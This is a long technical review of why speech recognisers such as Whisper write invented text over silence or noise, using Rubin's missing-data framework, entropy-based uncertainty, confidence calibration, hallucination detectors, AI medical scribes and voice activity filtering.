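Suppose "mask" and "task" are equally likely in a given sentence, but noise hides the first sound of "mask" 30% of the time and the first sound of "task" only 10% of the time, because "t" begins with a sharp burst. A listener who reasons only that the word must be one or the other gives each a probability of 50%. But half-hearing the word is itself evidence for "mask", and the correct probability is

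$$\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.1}=0.75.$$

Jaeger describes the mistake as confusing $U$ happening with somebody observing $U$. The same confusion produces the wrong answer to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens one of three doors and many people overlook how the host chose it. Jaeger also argues that the condition is hard to satisfy by accident. The processes that satisfy it robustly are those that coarsen completely at random, meaning that how the values merge does not depend on the true value. A network that cuts off the start of every tenth word would qualify, but noise that hides some consonants more than others would not.

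For speech recognition, the advantage of sets is that they can include "nobody spoke". Faint noise might correspond to the set {nobody spoke, a very quiet word}, while an empty room corresponds to {nobody spoke}. A recogniser that transcribes an empty room as "thank you" has produced a value outside the set, while one that transcribes a half-heard "mask" as "task" has produced the wrong value from within it. Word error rate counts both as errors, but only the first has no basis in the input.

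### Why the classes do not predict when a model writes

Rubin's classes describe how gaps arise and when filling them biases a result. Whether a model fills a gap depends largely on the model. Borodin and colleagues compared recognisers on the same clips without speech, and some invented text on almost every clip while others did so on almost none.

Transcripts can contain invented text even when data are missing completely at random, the safest class for statistics. Barański and colleagues chose where to add non-speech audio without regard to what the speaker said, which is about as close to "completely at random" as an experiment can get. Whisper still invented text in nearly half of the files with the longest additions.

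A defender of Rubin's categories could fairly answer that they were never meant to predict a program's behavior. They concern the accuracy of filled-in values, which matters for testing recognisers. A developer may test how well a model restores lost words by deleting words at random and checking its guesses. If the model restores 80% of them, that figure applies to other random gaps, such as those left by dropped packets. It will probably be too high for speakers who lose mainly the words they find hard to say, such as people with aphasia, because those words are also harder for the model to guess.

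An experiment could separate how often the model fills a gap from how accurately it does so. Researchers would take clearly spoken sentences and cover the same number of words with noise in three ways: at random, according to a logged noise level, and with the rarest words most likely to be covered. If the model fills the gaps equally often in all three versions but guesses right less often in the third, Rubin's categories predict how accurate the text is but not how often the model writes it.

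Psychologists have a method that would improve the experiment. *Phonemic restoration in Alzheimer's disease and semantic dementia* describes how Arthur Samuel played listeners words in which noise either replaced a speech sound or was added to it. A listener who cannot tell the two versions apart is filling the gap completely. The same comparison would show whether a recogniser's output depends on faint traces of the word or only on its context.

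### Silence missing from the training data

Rubin's categories may be more useful for explaining how a model learned to invent text. Developers decide which recordings and transcripts to train on, and every exclusion creates missing data. Most speech datasets leave out nearly all silence because their makers cut long recordings into segments that contain talking. A model trained on those segments has almost no examples of audio whose correct transcript is empty.

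Zolkepli measured the effect of such cutting by searching seven collections for invented text. He ran large-v3 on about 8,000 clips from each and kept a clip if the model produced words where a voice activity detector found no speech, or if it repeated a token at least six times in a row.

| Collection | Type of audio | Clips kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube, heavy background noise | 4,376 | 54.70% |
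| AMI | Meetings, distant microphones | 235 | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 33 | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Conference calls | 31 | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | Clean audio, unreliable transcripts | 9 | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 4 | 0.05% |
| People's Speech, "clean" part | Read speech | 1 | 0.01% |

GigaSpeech and AudioSet both draw on YouTube, but the share for AudioSet is 133 times as high. Zolkepli attributes the difference to segmentation, writing that the failures "live in what segmentation throws away". Elsewhere he says recording quality predicts the share, and AudioSet is also much noisier. The two explanations have different consequences for training, since a developer could add silence without adding noise.

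The way he searched for clips favors segmentation. Apart from repetition loops, which are rare, a clip could count only if the detector found no speech in it. The share is therefore roughly the product of two quantities:

$$\text{share kept}\approx P(\text{no speech detected})\times P(\text{words written}\mid\text{no speech detected}).$$

The second quantity varies with the type of sound, but not enough to explain the difference between AudioSet and GigaSpeech. In tests by Borodin and colleagues, large-v3 wrote text on 25% of silent clips and 97% of music clips, a factor of about four. Even if GigaSpeech's clips without detected speech were all silent and AudioSet's were all music, a factor of more than thirty would have to come from the share of such clips in each collection. If the model wrote words on 90% of them in both collections, they would make up about 61% of AudioSet and 0.5% of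 GigaSpeech.

Noise could also affect the first quantity, because a detector may miss a voice that is far from the microphone or under loud noise. The model's words would then count as an invention even if somebody had said them. This may partly explain why the share for AMI, with its distant microphones, is seven times that for GigaSpeech. But missed voices would have to be extremely common to explain most of AudioSet's 54.70%. Running the model on the pieces that GigaSpeech's makers cut away would test this directly. If it invented text there as often as on AudioSet, noise would matter little.

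The table mainly shows how much speech-free audio each collection contains, not how often Whisper invents text in everyday use. It also supports Zolkepli's warning that researchers who test a recogniser only on carefully cut speech will conclude that invention is rare.

Whether an exclusion distorts what a model learns depends on how developers choose what to exclude, and here Rubin's distinction is directly relevant. Take the earlier example of 1,000 silent windows, 50 of which have a stray caption such as "Thanks for watching". A developer wants to keep fewer silent windows and has three possible rules:

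| Rule | Captioned windows kept | Blank windows kept | Share with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one in ten of all silent windows | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Keep every captioned window and one in ten of the blank ones | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Keep no silent windows | 0 | 0 | – |

Under the first rule, which captions are discarded depends only on the sound, so they are MAR, and the share of silence with text stays at the correct 5%. Under the second rule, it depends on the captions themselves, so they are MNAR, and the model learns that text accompanies a third of all silence. The developer could correct this by counting each remaining blank window ten times during training, but only if they knew that the rule had removed nine in ten.

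The third rule also depends only on the sound, but it leaves the model with no examples of silence. Mohan and Pearl exclude such cases from most of their theory by requiring that some complete examples exist for every combination of variables. Without this requirement, they note, the missing cases "can be arbitrary". Nothing in the training data determines what the model should write over silence, so its output there depends on how it generalizes from speech. Collections cut down to speech, such as GigaSpeech, come close to following this rule.

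Developers who train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts usually exclude further data by deleting transcripts that look invented. Zolkepli argues that this removes the examples from which a new model could learn that Whisper was wrong. Clips without speech also tend to be deleted, because Whisper's text for them looks like garbage. The argument is plausible, but he did not test it on the models he names, such as Distil-Whisper.

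A lack of silence in the training data might help explain why OWSM, which was trained on research collections, has a very high rate of invented text. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Whisper's training data did include some silent windows, and recognisers with a blank symbol can output nothing for silence without training on many such windows.

### Language models filling in tables

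The most direct test of Rubin's classes on generative models uses data tables. In *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the values from 29 tables and asked five language models to fill the gaps. They compared the results with those of six other methods, including MICE, which predicts each incomplete column from the others in turn, and missForest, which does the same with decision trees.

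The researchers controlled how values went missing. Under MCAR, every value was equally likely to be missing. Under MAR, a value's chance of being missing depended on the value in a related column. Under MNAR, the highest values in a column were the most likely to be missing. They measured the typical error as a fraction of the column's range, so 0.2 means an error of about 20% of the distance between the lowest and highest values. The table gives results for two language models and the two strongest older methods. The results for real tables use 20% missing values, and those for synthetic tables are averages over all three amounts of missing data.

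| Method | Real, MCAR | Real, MAR | Real, MNAR | Synthetic, MCAR | Synthetic, MAR | Synthetic, MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.308 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.422 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.188 | 0.196 | 0.345 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.433 |
| missForest | 0.242 | 0.283 | 0.453 | 0.188 | 0.224 | 0.425 |
| MICE | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.475 | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.429 |

All eleven methods made their largest errors under MNAR, at every amount of missing data. This is the same problem as with the inaudible patients, but in tables. When the high values are missing, the remaining ones are too low to guide the estimates. Part of the increase in error occurs simply because extreme values are harder to guess than typical ones, even with an unbiased method.

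On the real tables, the two language models clearly beat the older methods. On the nine synthetic tables, MICE was best under MCAR and MAR, and all four methods were nearly equal under MNAR. Prior knowledge probably explains the difference. The researchers chose the real tables by asking a Gemini model to name public data sets, and the list includes some of the most widely used in machine learning, such as measurements of iris flowers. A language model may have learned what such columns usually contain, or may even have memorized some of the missing values. That knowledge is useless for the synthetic columns, which don't describe anything real.

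This resembles a decoder prior in speech recognition. Expectations from training help when a gap is typical of the training data but can mislead otherwise. However, the experiment does not show whether the mechanism affects whether a model fills a gap, because the instructions forbade the models to return a question mark or "NaN", the usual code for an empty cell.

Mangussi and colleagues also report how often each model hallucinated on the synthetic tables, but their measure has little to do with invention. If a model's reply had the wrong number of columns, an empty cell or another formatting fault, the program queried the model again, up to three times, and filled the gaps with column means if the fault persisted. The hallucination rate is how often the program had to use column means. It was 14.94% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 1.85% for Mistral's Devstral 2, and zero for Gemini, Claude and Xiaomi's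 MiMo-V2-Flash.

This measure would count a cell the model left empty as a hallucination, but not a plausible false number. Gemini could therefore have a rate of zero even though its typical error under MNAR on the same tables was 42% of a column's range.

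## Reporting how certain a filled-in passage is

Rubin's classes help an analyst judge whether filled-in values are likely to be wrong on average. A reader also needs to know how uncertain a particular result is. Rubin devised pooling rules for data tables that combine the results from several filled-in versions of a table into one estimate with a suitable margin of error, but there are no equivalent rules for transcripts.

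### Rubin's pooling rules

Suppose an analyst fills the gaps in a table $m$ times and calculates the same quantity, such as an average income, from each completed table. Table $l$ gives an estimate $\hat Q_l$ and a variance $U_l$, which is the square of the ordinary standard error. The pooled estimate $\bar Q$ is the mean of the estimates, and the within-imputation variance $\bar U$ is the mean of the variances:

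$$\bar Q=\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^{m}\hat Q_l,\qquad \bar U=\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^{m}U_l.$$

$\bar U$ reflects the fact that the survey reached only some people. The between-imputation variance $B$ measures how far the estimates differ because the filled-in values differ. The total variance $T$ combines the two, and $\lambda$ is the share of it due to the missing data:

$$B=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l=1}^{m}(\hat Q_l-\bar Q)^2,\qquad T=\bar U+\Bigl(1+\frac1m\Bigr)B,\qquad \lambda=\frac{(1+1/m)\,B}{T}.$$

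The factor $1+1/m$ allows for the analyst having only $m$ draws instead of infinitely many.

Suppose five completed tables give estimates of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, each with a variance of 1.5. The pooled estimate is 12. The squared distances from 12 add up to 10, so $B$ is 10/4, or 2.5. The total variance is 1.5 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 4.5, and the share due to missing data is 3/4.5, or 0.67.

An analyst who filled the table only once might get 10 and report a 95% interval from 7.6 to 12.4, while another might get 14 and report 11.6 to 16.4. Neither would notice that their interval left out two thirds of the uncertainty, because $B$ cannot be calculated from a single draw. The pooled interval, with Rubin's adjustment for the small number of draws, runs from 7.2 to 16.8.

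The rules give an average of 35.3 and a standard error of 6.6 for the three random draws in the five-person income survey. The standard error is close to the 6.5 that results from leaving E's cell empty, which is reasonable because the analyst learned nothing about incomes from E's missing answer.

Pooling works only if the draws vary enough. Rubin called an imputation method proper if, roughly, its pooled estimates centre on what the complete data would have given and its variances match the real uncertainty over repeated samples and patterns of missing data. The draws must therefore reflect both the spread between people and the analyst's uncertainty about the distribution the draws come from.

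Copying incomes from the four people who answered ignores that further uncertainty, because it assumes nobody could earn anything else. If ten more people had skipped the question, a better method would first draw a new set of four incomes from the original four, allowing repeats, and then fill every gap from the new set. One round might use 20, 20, 30 and 40 thousand dollars and the next 30, 50, 50 and 50, so the averages of the completed data would differ more between rounds than if every round copied from the original four.

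Even with a proper method, the pooling rules cannot detect a wrong assumption about why values are missing, such as the one that misled the clinic with the inaudible patients.

### Language models as implicit imputers

Stef van Buuren applies this reasoning to chatbots in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, published in May 2026. A language model that answers a question without the necessary background must fill in what is missing. Each randomly drawn answer resembles an estimate from one completed table. Van Buuren's criterion is that the answers should vary more when more of the background is missing.

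$B$ requires numbers, and most answers are words, so he measures their spread by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of draws that gave answer $k$. Entropy is zero if all ten draws agree and about 2.3 if all ten differ. He compares it with a simpler measure, confidence, which is the share of draws that gave the most common answer. Suppose five of ten draws agree. If the other five also agree with one another, entropy is 0.69, and if they all differ, it is 1.50. Confidence is 0.5 in both cases.

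The correspondence with Rubin's rules is incomplete. Entropy stands in for $B$, but van Buuren does not estimate a counterpart of $\bar U$, though he suggests that token probabilities might supply one. Without it, he cannot calculate what share of the uncertainty comes from missing information. His table of correspondences also writes this share as $B/T$, without the factor for a limited number of draws. In the example above, that would give 0.56 instead of 0.67.

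For the experiment, he took 400 paragraphs, with one question each, from SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini answered each question ten times in one to three words, at a temperature of 0.7. It did so at five context levels: the whole paragraph, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, and none of it.

As the paragraphs got shorter, accuracy fell and entropy rose, while confidence fell much more slowly. Across all 400 questions, the answers had 81% less entropy with the full paragraph than without it. The contrast between accuracy and confidence was greatest for 148 context-sensitive questions, which the model could answer consistently only with the paragraph. Accuracy on these fell to 0.05 but confidence was still 0.52, so the model gave its most common answer about half the time even though that answer was almost always wrong.

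This comparison puts confidence at a slight disadvantage. Confidence and accuracy are both proportions, so a reader can see that 0.52 is too high, but entropy can't be compared with accuracy in this way. A better test is how well each measure predicts accuracy across questions. With half the paragraph provided, entropy explained 24.3% of the variation in accuracy across the full sample, and confidence explained 18.6%. Van Buuren also points out that the context-sensitive subset favors entropy, because he included only questions with an entropy of at least 0.5 when the paragraph was missing.

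He sorts the questions that the model always answered correctly with the full paragraph into three cases, according to what happened without it.

| Case | Example question | Answers without the paragraph | Entropy | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50? | Denver Broncos (correct) | 0 | 54 |
| Biased | What does AFC stand for? | Asian Football Confederation (wrong) | 0 | 41 |
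| Uncertain | What was the theme of Super Bowl 50? | "Legacy Game", "Celebration of Champions" and others | 1.33 | 175 |

In the memorized case, the model could answer correctly from its training, without the paragraph. In the biased case, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Entropy is about zero in both, so agreement between draws does not distinguish a memorized fact from a consistent mistake. Of the 95 questions in these two groups, 43% were in the biased one.

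Van Buuren suspects that this kind of bias comes from softmax, the step that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. He proposes drawing answers from a pool of comparable cases instead, as some imputation programs do, but has not tested the idea. Softmax can represent an even spread over many answers, so the bias seems more likely to come from what the model learned in training.

The experiment removed text only by cutting off the end of the paragraph. Van Buuren leaves a comparison of missingness mechanisms (MCAR, MAR and MNAR) for later work. Entropy may be less informative when text is missing because of what it contained.

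### Ten draws over a silent recording

A recogniser that writes "thank you" in all ten transcripts of a silent recording has an entropy of zero, as did the model that kept answering "Asian Football Confederation". This probably matters in practice because invented text is so repetitive. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators marked invented text in the output of seven recognisers on company earnings calls. Ten phrases made up 59% of the inventions by Whisper large-v3 and 83% of those by NVIDIA's Parakeet.

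Those figures suggest that the decoder prior often favors a few phrases heavily, but they do not give the entropy for any single clip, because they compare different recordings rather than repeated draws from one. Thirteen phrases, including "thank you" and "okay", appeared in the invented text from all seven recognisers. Agreement between two recognisers is therefore weaker evidence that somebody spoke than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

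Entropy does better with long, rambling inventions, which tend to change between runs, as Koenecke and colleagues found when they ran Whisper twice.

The spread also depends on the sampling temperature, which the user can set. Suppose a recogniser gives a stock phrase a probability of 70% and an empty transcript 30% over a silent window, and the choice depends on a single token.

| Temperature | Probability of the phrase | Entropy | Chance that all ten draws contain the phrase |
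|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70% | 0.61 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 0.54 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.43 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.07 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The recording and the model are the same in every row. Multiple imputation has no setting equivalent to temperature, because the statistician derives the spread of the draws from the data and an explicit model. A transcript that reported entropy would also have to give the temperature, because entropies at different temperatures are not comparable. Whisper's first attempt normally uses a temperature of zero, which leaves no spread to measure.

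A more basic problem is that silence differs from missing context. When van Buuren withholds a paragraph, the answer still exists but the model cannot find it, so varied answers are appropriate. If a recogniser produced ten different sentences from a recording of an empty room, the high entropy would look like appropriate uncertainty about what was said, even though nobody had spoken.

### A report in two parts

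A transcript could avoid this confusion by reporting two things about each doubtful passage. The speech probability is the chance that anyone spoke at all. The word distribution lists what the person may have said, on the assumption that somebody did speak. With $x$ for the recording, the probability of particular words is

$$P(\text{words}\mid x)=P(\text{speech}\mid x)\times P(\text{words}\mid\text{speech},x).$$

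A single entropy mixes the two kinds of doubt. If $W$ is the transcript, which is empty when nobody spoke, and $S$ records whether anybody did, then

$$H(W)=H(S)+P(\text{speech})\,H(W\mid\text{speech}).$$

Suppose a murmur is equally likely to be noise or the word "yes". The entropy is 0.69 nats. It is also 0.69 nats if somebody certainly spoke and the word is equally likely to be "mask" or "task". A doctor reading the transcript would want to know whether it is uncertain that anyone spoke or only which word they said.

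The table gives four invented examples and a way to print each one.

| Passage | Speech probability | Word distribution | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 2% | "thank you" 90%, other words 10% | Nothing |
| Faint murmur | 50% | "thank you" 90%, other words 10% | [possible speech: "thank you"] |
| Word under a passing lorry | 99% | "mask" 75%, "task" 25% | [mask or task] |
| Answer under a cough | 99% | "yes" 50%, "no" 50% | [inaudible answer] |

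If a recogniser reported only its confidence in the words, "thank you" would score 90% in both the empty room and the murmur. Multiplying that score by the speech probability gives 1.8% for the empty room and 45% for the murmur. The format also suits the pause when a speaker with aphasia searches for a word and gives up. The speech probability for that pause should be low even if the speaker had a word in mind, because the transcript records what people said.

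The probability of speech in each passage is hard to obtain. Whisper gives one no-speech probability for a whole window of up to 30 seconds, and that probability is often low even when the window contains only noise. A voice activity detector works on shorter stretches, but its scores would need checking against recordings that people have labeled for speech.

Some evidence suggests that the sound contains more information than Whisper's filter uses. Aparin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's summaries of non-speech clips to predict which clips would get past the filter. Given one clip that got past large-v3's filter and one that did not, the classifier ranked the first higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier predicts when the filter will fail, which is not quite the same as estimating whether anybody spoke.

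Xu and colleagues trained a recogniser to estimate how uncertain the audio signal is and to use that estimate when transcribing. It produced text on 4.5% of their difficult noise clips, compared with at least 25% for the other systems they tested. They credit most of the improvement to the component that passes the uncertainty estimate to the decoder. The result supports estimating separately whether speech is present, but it does not show that the estimate is accurate enough to print as a percentage.

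### Do word confidence scores expose inventions?

Many speech programs attach a confidence score to each word, usually based on the probability the decoder assigned to the word's tokens. To be useful, these scores need to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the words with a score of 80% are correct. They also need to separate correct words from wrong ones. A recogniser that was right 80% of the time and gave every word a score of 80% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone find the errors.

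Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested both properties on the English-only model Whisper medium.en. They mixed 400 spoken sentences with noise that rose and fell like speech but contained no words. In the loudest conditions, with noise at roughly 3 to 63 times the power of the voice, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong yet had a confidence of at least 0.7.

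The team then trained a small add-on program to find such tokens and lower their scores. This reduced the share from 11.1% to 6.6%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 8.6 to 3.6 percentage points. However, the scores barely improved at separating correct tokens from wrong ones. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, filtering by the original scores let through 28.8% of the wrong tokens and rejected 28.8% of the correct ones, compared with 27.8% of each after the correction.

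Huo and colleagues first removed obvious inventions, so their figures mainly concern misheard words. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on inventions. It uses the 3,611 Whisper large-v3 transcripts in the HALAS collection, 858 of which contain text that annotators marked as invented.

They first gave a simple classifier the three values that Whisper uses to judge a transcript: the average log-probability, the no-speech probability and the compression ratio, which rises when text repeats. Its F1 score was 23.6%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged transcripts that contain inventions) with recall (the share of inventions that the classifier flags). Flagging every transcript in the collection would score 38%. A different threshold for flagging might have raised the classifier's score, but these three values are clearly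 a poor basis for an automatic warning.

Features of the text worked somewhat better. A classifier using measures such as characters per second and how predictable the wording was reached 37.7%. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, judging the transcripts without the correct text, reached 32.8%. Fluent inventions are hard to detect from the text because they look like ordinary speech.

The best detector that did not need the correct transcript examined the internal states of Whisper's decoder as it generated text. On new recordings, it reached an F1 of 62.1%, with a precision of 58.1% and a recall of 66.7%. A warning system built on it would miss a third of the transcripts containing invented text, and more than two in five of its warnings would be false. Recall rose to 75% for recordings longer than eight seconds.

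These results come from unusually difficult speech. HALAS contains recordings on which the seven recognisers disagreed most, and its annotators excluded any recording without speech. The collection therefore tests whether a detector can find a few invented words among real ones. Text invented over added noise or silence may be easier to find. A simpler detector, also based on decoder states and trained on HALAS, had an F1 of 56.1% on the HALAS test recordings and 77.3% on speech to which researchers had added non-speech audio.

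The best signal may also vary with the recording. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) compares detection methods for two speech recognisers built on language models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. Measures of token uncertainty did better on noisy phone conversations. Attention, the pattern of which parts of the input the model used for each token, was more useful on parliamentary speeches, which resembled the detector's training data.

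Another approach is to train a model specifically to produce confidence scores. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, trained Whisper to score each word of a finished transcript, given the recording. Even the smallest version outperformed a conventional confidence program on eight collections unlike its training data. One advantage is that the model scores a finished text, whereas an ordinary decoder probability for "you" is high simply because "thank" came before it. However, word scores of any kind cannot flag a word that the recogniser left out, because that word has no score.

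### Flags in census files and human transcripts

A record can mark a filled-in value without estimating its uncertainty. In the public files of the American Community Survey, for example, each wage has an allocation flag, which is 1 if the Census Bureau filled in, or "allocated", the figure and 0 if it did not. An analyst who distrusts the Bureau's method can set aside the flagged wages and handle the missing values another way. A calculation like Manski's range for the poverty rate requires doing so.

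Such a flag does not show how far the true value might be from the filled one. If the five-person survey marked E's income of 40 thousand dollars as allocated, a reader would know to be careful but could not recover the between-imputation variance. A good record would include both the flag, to mark the value as filled in, and the repeated draws, to show how uncertain it is.

Human transcribers have marks that come closer to a two-part report. In CHAT, the format AphasiaBank uses, "xxx" stands for speech the transcriber could not make out, a number in brackets gives the length of a pause, "+..." shows that the speaker trailed off, and "[?]" marks a best guess. These marks let a transcriber distinguish an unintelligible word from a silence or an unfinished sentence. The transcript of the Cinderella recording would end with "the prince and +...".

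Even careful listeners leave many gaps. HALAS corrected the reference transcripts for its difficult recordings and marked 14% of the examples as inaudible, after already discarding recordings that the original transcribers had tagged "inaudible". If developers also discard such recordings from their training data, a recogniser gets no examples of a marked gap. Whisper has a further obstacle to marking gaps, because its default settings forbid the square brackets in which many transcribers write "[inaudible]".

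### Medical notes and deleted recordings

Any of these reports is easier to check if the recording still exists. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, found that Nabla's Whisper-based medical tool erased the original audio, which the company said was for "data safety reasons". More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool. Nabla said that it knew Whisper could invent text and was working to reduce the problem, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note.

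William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Deleting the recording also rules out most of the remedies in this section, because nobody can then transcribe the consultation again, generate ten versions of the transcript, estimate the speech probability with a better detector or ask a second listener. The equivalent in a survey would be to write a guess into the blank cell, then destroy the questionnaire and the respondent's address.

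Many services now delete recordings quickly, though practice varies. OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* states that the company deletes the audio immediately after transcription. SimplePractice, which makes software for therapists, does the same and keeps the transcript for at most seven days. Jane, which makes clinic software, deletes the recording by default once a draft note exists, but lets clinics keep it. UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days. According to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, UCLA Health keeps them for 14 days and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot for up to 90. Commure's *data retention policy* sets a retention period of six years.

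Clinics have good reason to delete recordings of medical visits, which are highly sensitive and could do lasting harm if leaked. But a clinic could keep the few seconds of audio around each doubtful passage and delete the rest, or at least store the speech probability and the alternative wordings before deleting all of the audio.

Two studies from 2026 count invented content separately from other errors in notes written by AI scribes. These programs typically transcribe a medical consultation and then use a language model to summarize the transcript. Either step can add invented content, so the counts do not measure speech recognition alone.

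In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe and rated 356 of its draft notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 41 notes (11.5%) contained information that nobody had discussed. They separately counted omissions (18% of notes) and real remarks that the scribe had included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person (9.3%). The physicians considered the invented content potentially serious in nine notes.

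The physicians relied on their memory of the visit, usually within hours of it. A physician may remember enough to notice an illness that nobody mentioned, but not a small change to a dose. Memory also fades, so this check is soon lost. In a larger set of 960 notes from the same pilot, physicians left 14.9% unedited.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) could compare notes with transcripts in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Most were recordings made for research or scenarios that the team wrote, and none involved a real patient's care. Several AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors and tried to refute each suspected one. They confirmed 618 errors in 31.3% of the notes. Additions made up 29.3% of the errors and omissions 23.1%, and most of the rest were details that the scribe had recorded wrongly.

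Some of the additions filled gaps in the audio. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The patient had spoken and only the words were missing, so the correct entry was "inaudible answer". In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

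Fox and colleagues found 93 cases of an invented name or sex, or about 49 after merging repeated reports of the same error. They did not count how often a scribe correctly marked a detail as unknown, so the study cannot show what share of inaudible details the scribes filled in. A clinic's patient records would also have supplied many of the names.

The overall rate depends heavily on the standard of proof. When the team reviewed a sample of the suspected errors again, it confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The confirmed findings seem reliable, since a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a different sample. The rate also depends on whether errors are counted by sentence or by note. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written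 notes. If such sentences occurred independently, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

Outside research, patients often have to find the errors themselves. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a warning from Healthwatch England, the country's patient watchdog. One AI scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. If the recording is gone by the time a patient reads such a note, the only evidence against it is what the patient and the doctor remember.

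## Stopping a recogniser from writing over silence

Marking a doubtful passage leaves the invented text in the record, so developers also try to keep it out. Some place a filter before or after the recogniser, and others change the recogniser itself. Any of these methods can also remove spoken words, and most studies check for this only on clear audiobook readings.

### Removing silence before transcription

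The most common filter is a voice activity detector. A program discards every stretch of audio that the detector scores below a threshold. The choice of detector matters a good deal. In a test by Barański and colleagues, Whisper had a word error rate of 8.0% with Silero and 68.3% with WebRTC, another popular detector, on the same recordings.

Even Silero mistakes some noise for speech. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% for it on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, so it may mistake up to 40% of such clips for speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala had better results with WhisperX, a package that removes non-speech before running Whisper. It still produced text for an average of 5.24% of clips from three sound collections, compared with 47.23% for Whisper large-v3 with only its no-speech threshold.

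The opposite error is deleting speech. OpenAI warns in its technical reference that a higher threshold "will require louder audio to activate the model". In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on whispered speech by running Whisper large-v3 with two detectors, Silero and TEN. In some runs the detector only chose where to cut the recording into segments, and in others it also dropped the audio it classed as silence.

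| Test | Silero cuts | Silero drops | TEN cuts | TEN drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, quiet room | 8.3% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Word error rate, one person whispering | 10.1% | 51.4% | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| Word error rate, 107 people whispering | 11.5% | 38.3% | – | 14.4% |
| Clips without speech that produced text | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Dropping the audio that Silero did not class as speech stopped all the invented text, but it also removed much of the whispered speech. The vocal cords don't vibrate in a whisper, and Silero classed only 37% of whispered audio as speech, compared with 79% for TEN. Even with Silero's threshold lowered to 0.2, the error rate for the single speaker was 41.1%. A developer who tested only ordinary speech would have seen a slight improvement. Mansoor and colleagues work for a company that makes dictation software, but they have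 released their code and transcripts, and the result holds across the 107 outside speakers.

Google's Project Euphonia, which collects recordings of people with speech disorders, found a similar problem. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (Jiang, Tobin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a detector marked about 8,000 of 825,000 recordings as containing no speech. Speech therapists listened to 596 of those and heard speech in 47.7%. If that sample was typical, the detector wrongly rejected only about half a percent of the 825,000.

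However, the losses fall unevenly across speakers. The error was most common for people who had lost their larynx or had vocal cord paralysis, multiple sclerosis or Down syndrome. For 20 speakers with these conditions, the detector would have rejected about 4,000 of 32,000 recordings, and a second detector would have rejected about 500. Jiang and colleagues decided not to use any detector to prepare their data.

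Whisper's built-in silence check can also mistake speech for silence. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) reports word error rates for large-v3 of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for a control group. The highest error rates came from long passages of invented text and from speech that Whisper had wrongly treated as silence. A stricter check would reduce the invented text but cause Whisper to miss more speech.

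### Deleting known phrases afterwards

A phrase list works on the finished transcript, so it removes a faint word that Whisper transcribed correctly only if the word is on the list. Barański's team left "thank you" off theirs because people say it often. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala included it in their list of eleven phrases, along with "I'm sorry", "the end" and "you". If a patient answered only "I'm sorry", that list could remove the whole answer from the transcript.

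Suppose a recording has 900 spoken segments and 100 silent ones. Nine of the spoken segments are a real "thank you", and Whisper invents the phrase ten times over the silent ones. Deleting the phrase everywhere removes the ten inventions but also the nine real remarks. Zolkepli concludes that a list of phrases to delete works only once a program has already determined that the audio contains no speech.

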